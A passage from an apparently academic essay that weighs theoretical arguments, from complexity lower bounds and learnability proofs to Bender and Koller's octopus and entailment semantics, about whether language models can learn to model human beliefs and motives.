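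Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), argues more specifically that accuracy collapses past a certain number of reasoning steps, and that this number depends only on a model's layers and the length of its internal lists of numbers. Guo found this limit to be between 19 and 31 steps in 12 transformer designs. Further training on examples of ideal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

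If this claim is meant to cover every transformer that writes out its steps, it is hard to reconcile with the proofs that a fixed number of layers can carry out polynomially many written steps. Guo's measurements may still show how far current models get on certain tasks. But Guo also finds that in software work, systems with tools do better than reasoning models alone. If a tool such as a notebook or a calculator removes the ceiling, then the ceiling doesn't apply to many of the systems people use, because they have such tools.

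### Running time and the refuted hypotheses

Some theorems limit how fast a transformer can run, whatever it has learned. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* that no method of computing a transformer's exact output can be much faster than computing each head separately. For a transformer with *L* layers, *H* heads per layer and a text of *N* tokens, that takes about L × H × N² steps.

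That proof assumes either the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis or a weaker statement that follows from it, and part of the support for this assumption has since collapsed. Both the strong and ordinary versions of the hypothesis concern satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that every condition in a list holds. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* attempts. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, even when each condition involves only three variables, the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. The strong version holds that as conditions involve more variables, the growth rate of the best possible method's running time gets ever closer to that of 2^*n*.

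In October 2026, OpenAI announced a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of *n*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this refutes the ordinary hypothesis and therefore the strong one, which implies it. Results that depended on either hypothesis have lost that support but may still be true.

Saha and colleagues' theorem still follows from the weaker statement. That statement is that it takes about *n*³ steps to search *n* short strings of bits for three such that, at every position, at least one of the three has a 0. The strong hypothesis used to be a good reason to believe this, but it no longer is.

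OpenAI's method will not speed up computers in practice. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it is no better than trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

A second theorem by Saha and colleagues covers transformers that represent each token by a list of numbers about as long as the text. It assumes only that multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices (square tables of numbers) takes more than about *N*² steps. That assumption has gained support. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports a proof that the best possible exponent is 2.25. With that exponent, such a transformer needs about L × H × N^2.25 steps.

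Neither theorem limits how well a transformer can understand Maria or Tom. They set a minimum on the computation needed to read a long text with exact attention, and companies already use that much. A limit on running time could matter if someone showed that human-level social modelling requires more computation than is practical, but neither theorem is about social modelling.

### Gödel, Penrose and what no program can do

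Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is broader than any of these limits because it concerns every computer program, so adding chain of thought, further training or external memory does not avoid it. If the argument were right about human thought in general, it would also undercut the reply that the brain shows what a finite machine can do.

Gödel showed how to take any consistent set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers and construct a statement that amounts to "these rules can't prove this statement". Because the rules are consistent, they can't prove it, so it is true. Penrose holds that a human mathematician can see that it is true, whatever the rules are. If so, no set of rules captures everything the mathematician can see, and since a computer program follows a set of rules, the mathematician's mind can't be a program.

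The usual reply is that the mathematician has seen less than Penrose supposes. Gödel's construction shows that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the rules themselves are enough to prove that conditional claim. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent. Rules that fully described the mathematician's own reasoning would be immensely complicated, and people do contradict themselves, so nobody could be sure that the rules never led to a contradiction.

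For example, no program can compute every Busy Beaver number. The number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* states can take before stopping, ignoring machines that never stop. Aaronson mentions a recent proof by Elliot Glazer that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the value of BB(230). But no human knows that value either, or has any known way to find it.

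Even someone who accepts Penrose's conclusion about mathematics must make two more assumptions to apply it to Maria and Tom. The first is that judging people draws on the same uncomputable ability, and the second is that no program could be right about them as often as people are. The second is especially hard to defend, because a program can give good answers to a problem that no program can solve perfectly. For any finite set of situations, a program could look up the right answers in a table. The table might be far too large for anyone to build or learn, but Gödel's theorem isn't about limits on size or learning.

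## Limits on what can be learned from examples

A program that predicts people well could exist, fit in a computer's memory and run quickly, but still be impossible to find by any method of training. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that AI with human-like behaviour is out of reach in this way. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They apply this to separate abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. One of their examples of a human ability is working out why a chess opponent has angrily left the room, so if they are right, the limit also applies to modelling people.

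### An engineer with perfect data

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of human behaviour from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it, *b*, and both are strings of 0s and 1s. The strings for situations have length *n*, so *n* measures how complicated the situations can be. Dr Ingenia has *K* bits of memory for the finished program.

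Of all the possible behaviours B, only a subset Bₛ is human-like in situation *s*. Suppose Tom comes home for his letter and there are eight things he could do, but a person would do only two of them: look in the drawer or ask Maria. A program that chose at random would pick one of these 25% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues define AI-by-Learning as the problem of finding a program A, of at most *K* bits, that does slightly better than chance on situations drawn from D:

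Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Dr Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n* or 1/*n*².

These terms are generous to Dr Ingenia, who has data without errors, may use any training method that anyone will ever invent, and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. The proof also works if every candidate program runs quickly, so the difficulty doesn't come from running the program. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers have a harder task, so if this one is intractable, theirs must be too. A task is intractable here if no method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with *n*.

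### Telling a pattern from noise

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. Each example is a string *x* of *n* bits with a label *y*, which is 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts the label correctly every time.
2. No program of at most *k* bits, however slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

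If *n* is 100 and *c* is 1/2, the limit in the second case is 50.1%. The task is to decide which case holds.

One case allows perfect prediction and the other allows almost none, but telling them apart is hard because nobody knows a general way to find the right program that is much better than searching. The number of examples needed is modest. A program that is wrong at least 1% of the time has a chance of at most 0.99^*m* of getting *m* random examples right. If programs are *k* bits long, there are roughly 2^*k* of them to consider, so about 70 examples per bit are enough to make it very unlikely that any bad program fits them all. For programs of 1,000 bits, that is 70,000 examples, but there are about 10^301 programs to search.

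In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. So Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient method if we assume a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP, which says that some of those problems can't be solved efficiently even by methods that make random choices.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose a method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently. Given a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, one would:

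1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run M many times, because any single run may fail.
3. Test each program that M produces on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program is clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Suppose *n* is 100 and, whenever a perfect program exists, each run of M has a 1% chance of producing a program that is right 51% of the time. After 500 runs, the chance of having at least one such program is over 99%. Testing each program on 300,000 fresh examples is enough to tell 51% from the 50.1% that the second case allows. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with *n*, so M would give an efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's theorem rules that out, so M can't exist.

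### Human behaviour or any behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the first step of this argument switches to a different learning problem. M was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but in the Perfect-vs-Chance problem it is given strings and labels that could come from almost anywhere. A method might learn very well from human data and fail on these, and its wrong answers about Perfect-vs-Chance wouldn't contradict Hirahara's theorem. The journal that had published the proof published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

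The change is easy to miss because van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for both distributions. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but in the proof it is any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time. They require in their appendix that the learning method, M, learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof works with that requirement, but it only shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

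The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels on photographs" throughout. Guerzhoy does this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to label them is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. To address what he calls the remote possibility that the network succeeded at an intractable task, Guerzhoy adds a second example, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof would imply that this obviously easy task is intractable too.

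Predicting text is an even closer comparison, because a base model has learned from examples of what people do, if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the behaviour. In the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3 guessed the exact next token 56% of the time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Even if 500 of those tokens were plausible at each point, a random choice would be plausible only 1% of the time. This result counts against the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that every AI produced in practice fails to meet even the low standard in their theorem. They could answer that web text covers only some human situations, and that failure sets in as situations get more complicated, but their theorem doesn't specify how long a situation must be before failure must set in.

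Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is NP-hard in general. A problem whose conditions each involve only two variables, for example, is easy to solve. Similarly, the theorem shows that some distributions are hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they simplified so much of it for Dr Ingenia. But they also required a method that can cope with every distribution, which makes the task harder.

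The reply doesn't prove that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable. They are right that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a feasible way of searching.

### What a repaired proof would need

To repair the proof, someone would first have to describe human behaviour mathematically. Guerzhoy points out that this behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues give some weight to the requirement that a program can sample the distribution efficiently, but this excludes very little. It still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would write. Someone could try to prove that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary despite its apparent structure.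 Guerzhoy would find such a proof highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't give one.

The proof would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same small features all over an image, which suits photographs. A method with a suitable bias for human behaviour might succeed where a search without one would take impossibly long. Perhaps nobody will ever find a good enough bias, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof of this.

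Another approach is to look for human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow instructions, so the data might include someone carrying out an encryption procedure that nobody can reverse. But people have limited working memory and would use pen and paper. Learning becomes easier if the data include what they wrote down, and the problem becomes artificial if the data leave it out. Nobody can predict the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, but this doesn't make the person hard to understand. Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary procedures, since they may mostly use known ones, and the training data may already contain the code for those.

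The limit on program size causes a problem that Guerzhoy doesn't raise. The proof sets *K* equal to *k*, so M cannot return a program larger than the perfect one it is looking for. If M could return a much larger program, that program might beat chance even in the second case, and step 4 would no longer distinguish the two cases. Developers, however, can train a network far larger than the smallest adequate program.

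Even a sound theorem about the whole mind might not cover social modelling. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because if people could learn the pieces and join them efficiently, they could build the whole efficiently. But this implies only that learning at least one piece, or joining them, is intractable. Learning to predict where Tom will look could still be feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that single abilities such as reasoning are intractable because each has to handle an unlimited range of situations. But an unlimited range can have a simple structure. For example, one short procedure can add any of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers.

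Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their conclusion. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they cite the 2024 proof as established, without discussing Guerzhoy's objection, and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. This wouldn't follow even if the proof were sound, because NP-hardness doesn't determine how many years any particular problem takes to solve. They also write that careful tests easily show today's systems to be unlike human minds, an empirical claim that the theorem can neither prove nor disprove.

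The article also argues that predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. Guest's example, in a press release from Radboud University, is that people made accurate tide tables long before they knew what causes tides, and nobody would say the tables explain tides. This is a fair objection to treating a language model as a theory of the mind, but it gives no reason to think a model can't predict people, since the tables predict tides very well.

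### When every pattern is equally likely

The no-free-lunch theorems show why a learner needs an inductive bias. Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe a situation, so that eight situations are possible, and a learner has seen whether Tom looks in the drawer in six of them. There are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, every learning method gets one of the two right on average. For any number of situations, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible patterns.

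The no-free-lunch theorems assume that every pattern is equally likely, including patterns in which people never look for things where they left them. Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular pattern a computer can produce. And if the theorems ruled out learning about people from examples, children couldn't do it either.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a limit on learning a language from correct sentences alone. In his proof, a language is a set of strings. A teacher lists its strings in any order, eventually including every one, and the learner guesses the language after each string. The learner succeeds if it reaches the right guess after finitely many strings and never changes it.

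jacktlab, in *Three limits on understanding language*, explains the difficulty informally. A learner that guesses too large a language may never find out, because the teacher never says which strings are wrong. A learner that guesses only the strings it has heard can never arrive at an infinite language.

Gold's theorem is that no method can learn every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. A teacher can repeat a few strings from the infinite language until the learner guesses a language with only those strings, then add another string, wait for the learner to adjust, and continue forever. If the learner always adjusts, it never settles on the infinite language. If it ever fails to adjust, it has failed to learn a finite one.

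Children learn languages anyway, and jacktlab lists some of the reasons. They don't need a perfect grasp of the language, they find out when others fail to understand them, and their brains may favour the kinds of language that people speak. Such a preference is an inductive bias, which narrows the set of candidate languages.

The frequency of sentences can also help a learner. In 1969, James Horning showed that a learner can identify grammars of a common type from correct sentences alone if the sentences appear as often as the grammar predicts. If a broader grammar implies that some kind of sentence is common, and it never appears, the learner has evidence against that grammar. Next-token training uses this kind of evidence. A model can learn that people don't search for letters in places they have no reason to consider, even if it never reads that statement, because stories in which people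 do so are rare.

Gold also required the learner to identify the language exactly. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner who only has to produce new correct strings can eventually do so for any infinite language on a list of candidates, even if the list is endless. Neither their result nor Gold's covers how long learning takes.

### Patterns with a secret key

Cryptography provides much stronger examples of patterns that can't be learned. A pseudorandom function is a short, fast program that uses a secret key to turn each input into an output, such as a 0 or a 1. If the function is secure, someone without the key can study any feasible number of examples and still predict the next output at most negligibly better than a coin toss would.

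The limit on program size that weakens van Rooij and colleagues' proof isn't a problem here, because no efficient learner can learn a secure function, however it represents what it has learned. But this argument needs the stronger assumption that secure functions exist. P ≠ NP alone isn't known to imply this, although much of the internet's security relies on such functions.

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Valiant used similar assumptions, including one about the difficulty of factoring, to prove that no efficient method can learn all fixed-depth circuits of majority gates from examples. Computer scientists use these circuits to describe what a transformer can compute in a single pass. So a transformer with the right parameters could probably compute some patterns that no efficient training on examples could teach it.

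Applying this to Maria and Tom would require showing that human behaviour contains such patterns. Guerzhoy mentions distributions in which a cryptographic hash function generates the behaviour, but notes that nobody has shown that these distributions arise naturally in human behaviour.

### Theorems about hallucination

Two theorems from around 2024 imply that language models must sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as facts. One, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By a statistical rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will give birthdays the model has never seen.

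A base model whose probabilities are accurate has to produce unseen birthdays about that often. Since it has no way to tell the right dates from the wrong ones, nearly all of these will be false. Kalai and Vempala's lower limit on the rate of hallucination is therefore roughly

share of facts that appear exactly once − error in the model's probabilities

with some small corrections. Their limit doesn't apply to facts that appear many times or that follow from a rule, such as sums. People can't guess strangers' birthdays either, but they can say that they don't know. Further training can teach a model to do the same, at the cost of making it a less faithful imitator of its training text. Where Tom thinks the letter is isn't an arbitrary fact, because it follows from what he saw.

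In the other theorem, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answers and the truth. They list all the models and all the questions. Then they construct a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, from the first two models' answers to the second question, and so on, so that every model on the list is wrong infinitely often.

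This argument works for any list of computable systems, including all the models anyone could ever build. It requires only that the truth can be any computable function, so that we can choose one that contradicts every model on the list. If the brain is computable, the list could also include every human being, and they would all be wrong infinitely often too.

### Missing the first step of a plan

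A limit can also come from how a learner gets its examples. The path puzzle that Cao and Vempala mention comes from Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. A model trained on the puzzle learns to continue a path but not to choose the right one. With five paths to choose from, it gets the first step right about 20% of the time.

Ordinary next-token training works if the model has to write the path backwards, from the target to the start, because each step is then easy to find from the one before. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore found a failure of one kind of training on one way of presenting the task, rather than a bound on learning from examples.

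Something similar could happen with conversations. Suppose Tom plans three questions that will lead Maria to admit she has the letter. A model trained on the transcript might learn to predict his second and third questions from the ones before, but never learn why he started by asking about her coat. However, Maria's first answer may show what Tom wanted, and in a novel he might explain his plan to a friend.

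### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy makes a more general argument against claims that human-level language is intractable, which is that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use it. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP, as a minority of experts do, is clearly better than believing that something exponentially unlikely happened.

However, evolution produced creatures that use language, and their behaviour then became the standard for what counts as human-like, so evolution had no existing target to match. A learner has to reproduce behaviour that is already fixed, which can be much harder, just as reversing a hash is much harder than computing one. A physical process could therefore easily produce minds whose behaviour no efficient method could learn from examples, without contradicting P ≠ NP.

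Intractability also describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger without limit. Evolution produced brains of a limited size, and no finite achievement can contradict P ≠ NP. This weakens Guerzhoy's argument, but it weakens van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion just as much. Developers also need only one system of a limited size, for situations of limited length, so if intractability doesn't rule out what evolution did, it doesn't rule out what developers are trying to do either.

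It is also unclear that an unlikely event on Earth would be so hard to accept, because of a possible selection effect that Guerzhoy mentions. If creatures with language arise on one planet in a trillion trillion, only those creatures can ask how likely they were, so our existence would be little evidence about the odds. Work on whether P ≠ NP may not decide the matter soon. *Respect the P v NP Problem* predicts that neither people nor machines will solve the problem in the author's lifetime, though AI's recent results in mathematics make such predictions risky.

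Children are better evidence than evolution, because they must learn to understand adults whose behaviour is already fixed. But some of their inductive bias may be inborn, and no theorem establishes whether a large network trained on text has a good enough bias.

### Applying the three conditions

To rule out human-level social modelling, a bound has to cover the systems people use, concern realistic situations, and set a ceiling below human performance. The cryptographic results largely meet the first condition because they cover every efficient way of learning from examples, including chain of thought and further training. The no-free-lunch theorems are just as broad. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is narrower because a model can avoid it by learning to decline to answer, and the path puzzle is narrower because developers can avoid it by changing the training task.

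These results are much harder to apply to realistic situations. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof depends on requiring a method that works for arbitrary distributions, Gold's on a teacher who tries to mislead the learner, and Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's on a truth designed to contradict the models. Nobody has shown that everyday human behaviour meets any of these conditions. Several of the results also don't distinguish models from people, because they would apply equally to a child.

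Cryptography suggests how a bound could meet all three conditions. Two people who share a secret key can predict each other's coded messages perfectly, while an outsider with a billion examples does no better than chance. If human brains had inborn machinery that worked like a shared key, people could understand each other by running it, but no efficient method could recover it from their behaviour.

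There is no evidence that anything in human psychology works like this, and most behaviour clearly doesn't. Even simple statistical models pick up patterns in what people say and do, whereas coded messages look random to an outsider. A proof that this limit rules out human-level understanding of people would have to identify some part of understanding others at which people do much better than chance but no efficient learner could, however much human behaviour it learned from.

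## Limits on what text reveals about minds

Even an ideal learner can find only what its data contain. If people's writing carries too little information about what they believe and want, better training methods can't make up for it. Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument that text falls short in this way, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

### An octopus on the line

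Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen land and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks for help making a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller tried the same request on GPT-2, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store.

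The argument behind the story goes like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. These intents concern things outside language.
2. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.
3. A language model's training data contain only form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
4. Form alone, in any quantity, doesn't carry enough information to learn the relation between expressions and intents.
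5. So a model trained only on form can't learn to understand language.
6. People constantly form new intents, so such a model will eventually use language differently from someone who understands it.

Understanding language is partly social modelling, because the listener must infer what the speaker intends. If Tom says "It's cold in here", Maria has to work out that he wants her to close the window. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression has in every context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to convey by it.

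The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Bender and Koller support with two more examples. In one, a model reads all the Java code on the website GitHub, without ever seeing what a program outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model gets English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the text to the photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are absurdly unfair, but argue that this is because the training data lack what the model would need.

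They also limit the argument to systems trained purely on form. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data in which people have marked how pieces of text are related, as in reading comprehension tests. People's ratings of a chatbot's replies add similar information, so the argument doesn't directly cover the models most people use.

### Failing to understand and predicting badly

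The fifth and sixth steps are different claims, and only the sixth is about performance. jacktlab illustrates the difference with a version of John Searle's Chinese room. In it, John memorises a huge book of rules for answering Chinese messages. His replies make perfect sense to people who read Chinese, but he has no idea what any of them mean. If a language model were like John, it would lack understanding but still predict what people say as well as anyone.

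Whether a model understands language also depends on how we define meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model might capture what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents what it refers to, even if the model has no access to the thing itself. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), found no definitive reason to think that such models could never understand language, though they didn't think it was obvious that the models could.

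None of this puts an upper limit on accuracy. The sixth step would, and Bender and Koller defend it by saying that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a learner that finds a general method doesn't need to memorise every case. GPT-3's success at simple addition disproved a similar prediction of theirs.

### What the octopus could work out

Scientists who study things they can't touch are in a similar position to the octopus. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) compares the octopus to an astronomer who watches lights move across the sky without knowing what they are. Astronomers proposed several wrong theories before they found a good one. They preferred simple theories that fitted the observations, and the octopus could do the same with theories about life on land. It might notice that some words become more common at high tide, work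 out which words are about tides, and then start to make sense of conversations about the moon and gravity.

Unlike many scientists, the octopus can't run experiments while it only listens. Guerzhoy accepts that this could slow it down, but points out that Johannes Kepler relied heavily on Tycho Brahe's existing observations.

A preference for simple theories comes from the learner rather than the text. jacktlab argues that one can't explain how to interpret a language in that language alone, because the reader would already have to know the language to understand the explanation. Someone with only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could learn which symbols go together, but not that one of them refers to dogs. So a learner, whether child or machine, needs an inductive bias or some other help from outside the text.

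Some evidence suggests that patterns in text can be matched to the world with little or no help. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review experiments that compare how separately trained systems arrange words and images. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "truck" in one system, and pictures of dogs are closer to pictures of cats than to pictures of trucks in the other, those relations help show which word goes with which pictures. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories this way with up to 100% accuracy, without any labelled pairs. On a standard set of images with ten categories, their method labelled 51.1% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

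This resembles Bender and Koller's test with the unconnected photographs, and it is evidence against the claim that such data contain nothing to link words to things. But sorting pictures into ten categories is much easier than understanding a sentence about them, and none of the categories was a motive or a belief.

The octopus comparison is a weaker objection, though, to learning about minds from text than to learning about coconuts. B has seen coconuts and the octopus hasn't, but nobody has seen Tom's belief that his letter is in the drawer. Maria infers it from what he says and does, and a writer could describe much of that too.

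### Proofs about meaning and form

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this dispute. Their learner sees only strings of symbols but can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Text sometimes provides this information. For example, a programmer might write a test asserting that a variable equals 3, and the assertion is probably true because programmers want their tests to pass.

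If each expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, the learner can work out exactly which expressions have the same value. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches the first one with the same value, and uses that string's position in the order to represent the meaning. "2+2" and "1+3" get the same position because both equal "4", though the procedure doesn't reveal what 4 is.

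The result is different when an expression's value can depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a set of programming languages based on Python, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages report whether some number *n* is less than M. Suppose the learner asks about *n* = 10, 500 and 9,000, and learns that all three are less than M. M could be infinite, or it could be 9,001. The learner can't rule out a secret number just above the largest one it tried, however many questions it asks, as long as the number of questions is finite. So it can't build a representation that works for every *n*.

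The proof requires the learner to always be right about numbers of any size and to stop asking questions before it faces new cases. Merrill and colleagues point out that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They also say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

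Similarly, if Tom has forgiven Maria for nine lies, neither a language model nor Maria can tell from that record whether he would forgive her for any number of lies or lose patience at the tenth.

### Meaning in the habits of speakers

A more encouraging result depends on assumptions about why people write. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, consider entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their simplest speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. For such speakers, a sentence *x* entails *y* exactly when

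P(x followed by y) = P(x followed by x)

Suppose people are equally likely to believe that a letter is in a coat, on a shelf or in a drawer. They can name any of these places, or say "It isn't in the drawer". Someone who believes it is in the coat has two true sentences to choose from and says each half the time, so "It's in the coat. It isn't in the drawer" has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. Saying "It's in the coat" twice has the same probability, which shows that "It's in the coat" entails "It isn't in the drawer". The reverse entailment fails. Saying "It isn't in the drawer" twice has a probability of 1/6, because people who believe the letter is on the shelf might also say it, while "It isn't in the drawer. It's in the coat" has a probability of only 1/12.

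In this example, an ideal model has to account for what the speaker might believe, even though no text labels those beliefs. After "It isn't in the drawer", there is a 50% chance that the speaker believes the letter is in the coat, and a speaker who believes this says so half the time. The model should therefore give "It's in the coat" a probability of 25%.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for more realistic speakers, called Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to inform a listener while keeping things short. The condition for entailment becomes

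P(x, y) / P(x, end) = P(y, y) / P(y, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. Roughly, *x* entails *y* if saying *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice.

This proof assumes that the model's probabilities are perfect and that the listener takes in everything the first time, so speakers gain nothing by repeating themselves. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test by counting sentences in a collection of text would require about 10 billion sentences to test four-word sentences, and about 10^17 to test ten-word ones. A model that generalises may need far fewer. However, the formula uses the probability of saying the same thing twice, which happens so rarely that training does little to make a model estimate it well.

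In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The scores separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance on several large datasets, but entailed sentences were more likely to follow, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. Models that predicted ordinary text better also did better on this reversed test.

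This is probably because people repeat themselves much more than Gricean speakers would. In six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed entirely from the five before them. Merrill and colleagues estimate that Gricean speakers would produce such sentences at most about 0.001% of the time. So their theory of speakers was wrong. But a model can learn when people repeat themselves without a correct theory of why they do, and these models had still picked up some information about entailment.

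### Motives that leave no trace

Entailment is a stable fact about a language, so a model can learn it from many speakers. Maria's reason for taking the letter is a fact about one person on one occasion, and a particular text may not reveal it. Write *M* for her motive, *T* for all the text a reader has, and *A* for the reader's answer. If the answer depends on her motive only through the text, then

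I(M; A) ≤ I(M; T)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is called the data processing inequality. Thinking for longer, or writing a longer chain of thought, can't give a reader or a model more information about Maria's motive than the text contained. They may get less, because some information is hard to extract, like the prime factors of a large number.

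Suppose Maria tells Tom, "I was keeping it safe for you." In 60% of cases like this, she is protecting him from bad news, and in 40% she is hiding something about herself. If she is equally likely to use these words either way, say 30% of the time, then

P(protecting | words) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.6

The words don't change the probabilities of her possible motives, so the best anyone can do is always guess "protecting", which is right 60% of the time. This applies to human readers as well as language models.

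A small difference in wording helps a little. Suppose that, when she says this, she adds "I swear" 10% of the time if she is protecting him and 30% of the time if she is hiding something. The best strategy is to guess "hiding" when she swears and "protecting" when she doesn't, which is right in 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 66% of cases. A model could learn these frequencies from thousands of similar stories, and might estimate them more accurately than most people do, but without other evidence it couldn't be right more than 66% of the time.

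Two motives may also look the same in one conversation and different elsewhere. If the letter contained good news, a protective Maria would probably hand it over. Merrill and colleagues (2022) show that an ideal model's probabilities can distinguish any two candidate meanings if some text is more likely under one than under the other. Their proof gives no way to extract the answer, which might not be computable. The same condition applies to motives. If two motives never lead to different words, they can't be distinguished from text alone, but distinguishing them also wouldn't improve a model's predictions of what people will say.

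This kind of limit can be lower than human performance when people have evidence that the text leaves out. In Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, people who heard conversations guessed the speakers' thoughts more accurately than people who read transcripts. If the gap came from information in the speakers' voices, a model with only the transcript might never match the listeners, but it would have the same evidence as the readers.

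### Watching and intervening

Another objection is that text can show which events go together but not what causes what. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, bases this objection on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of knowledge about causes. The first is association, or what to expect after observing something. The second is intervention, or what would happen if one made a change. The third is counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had been different.

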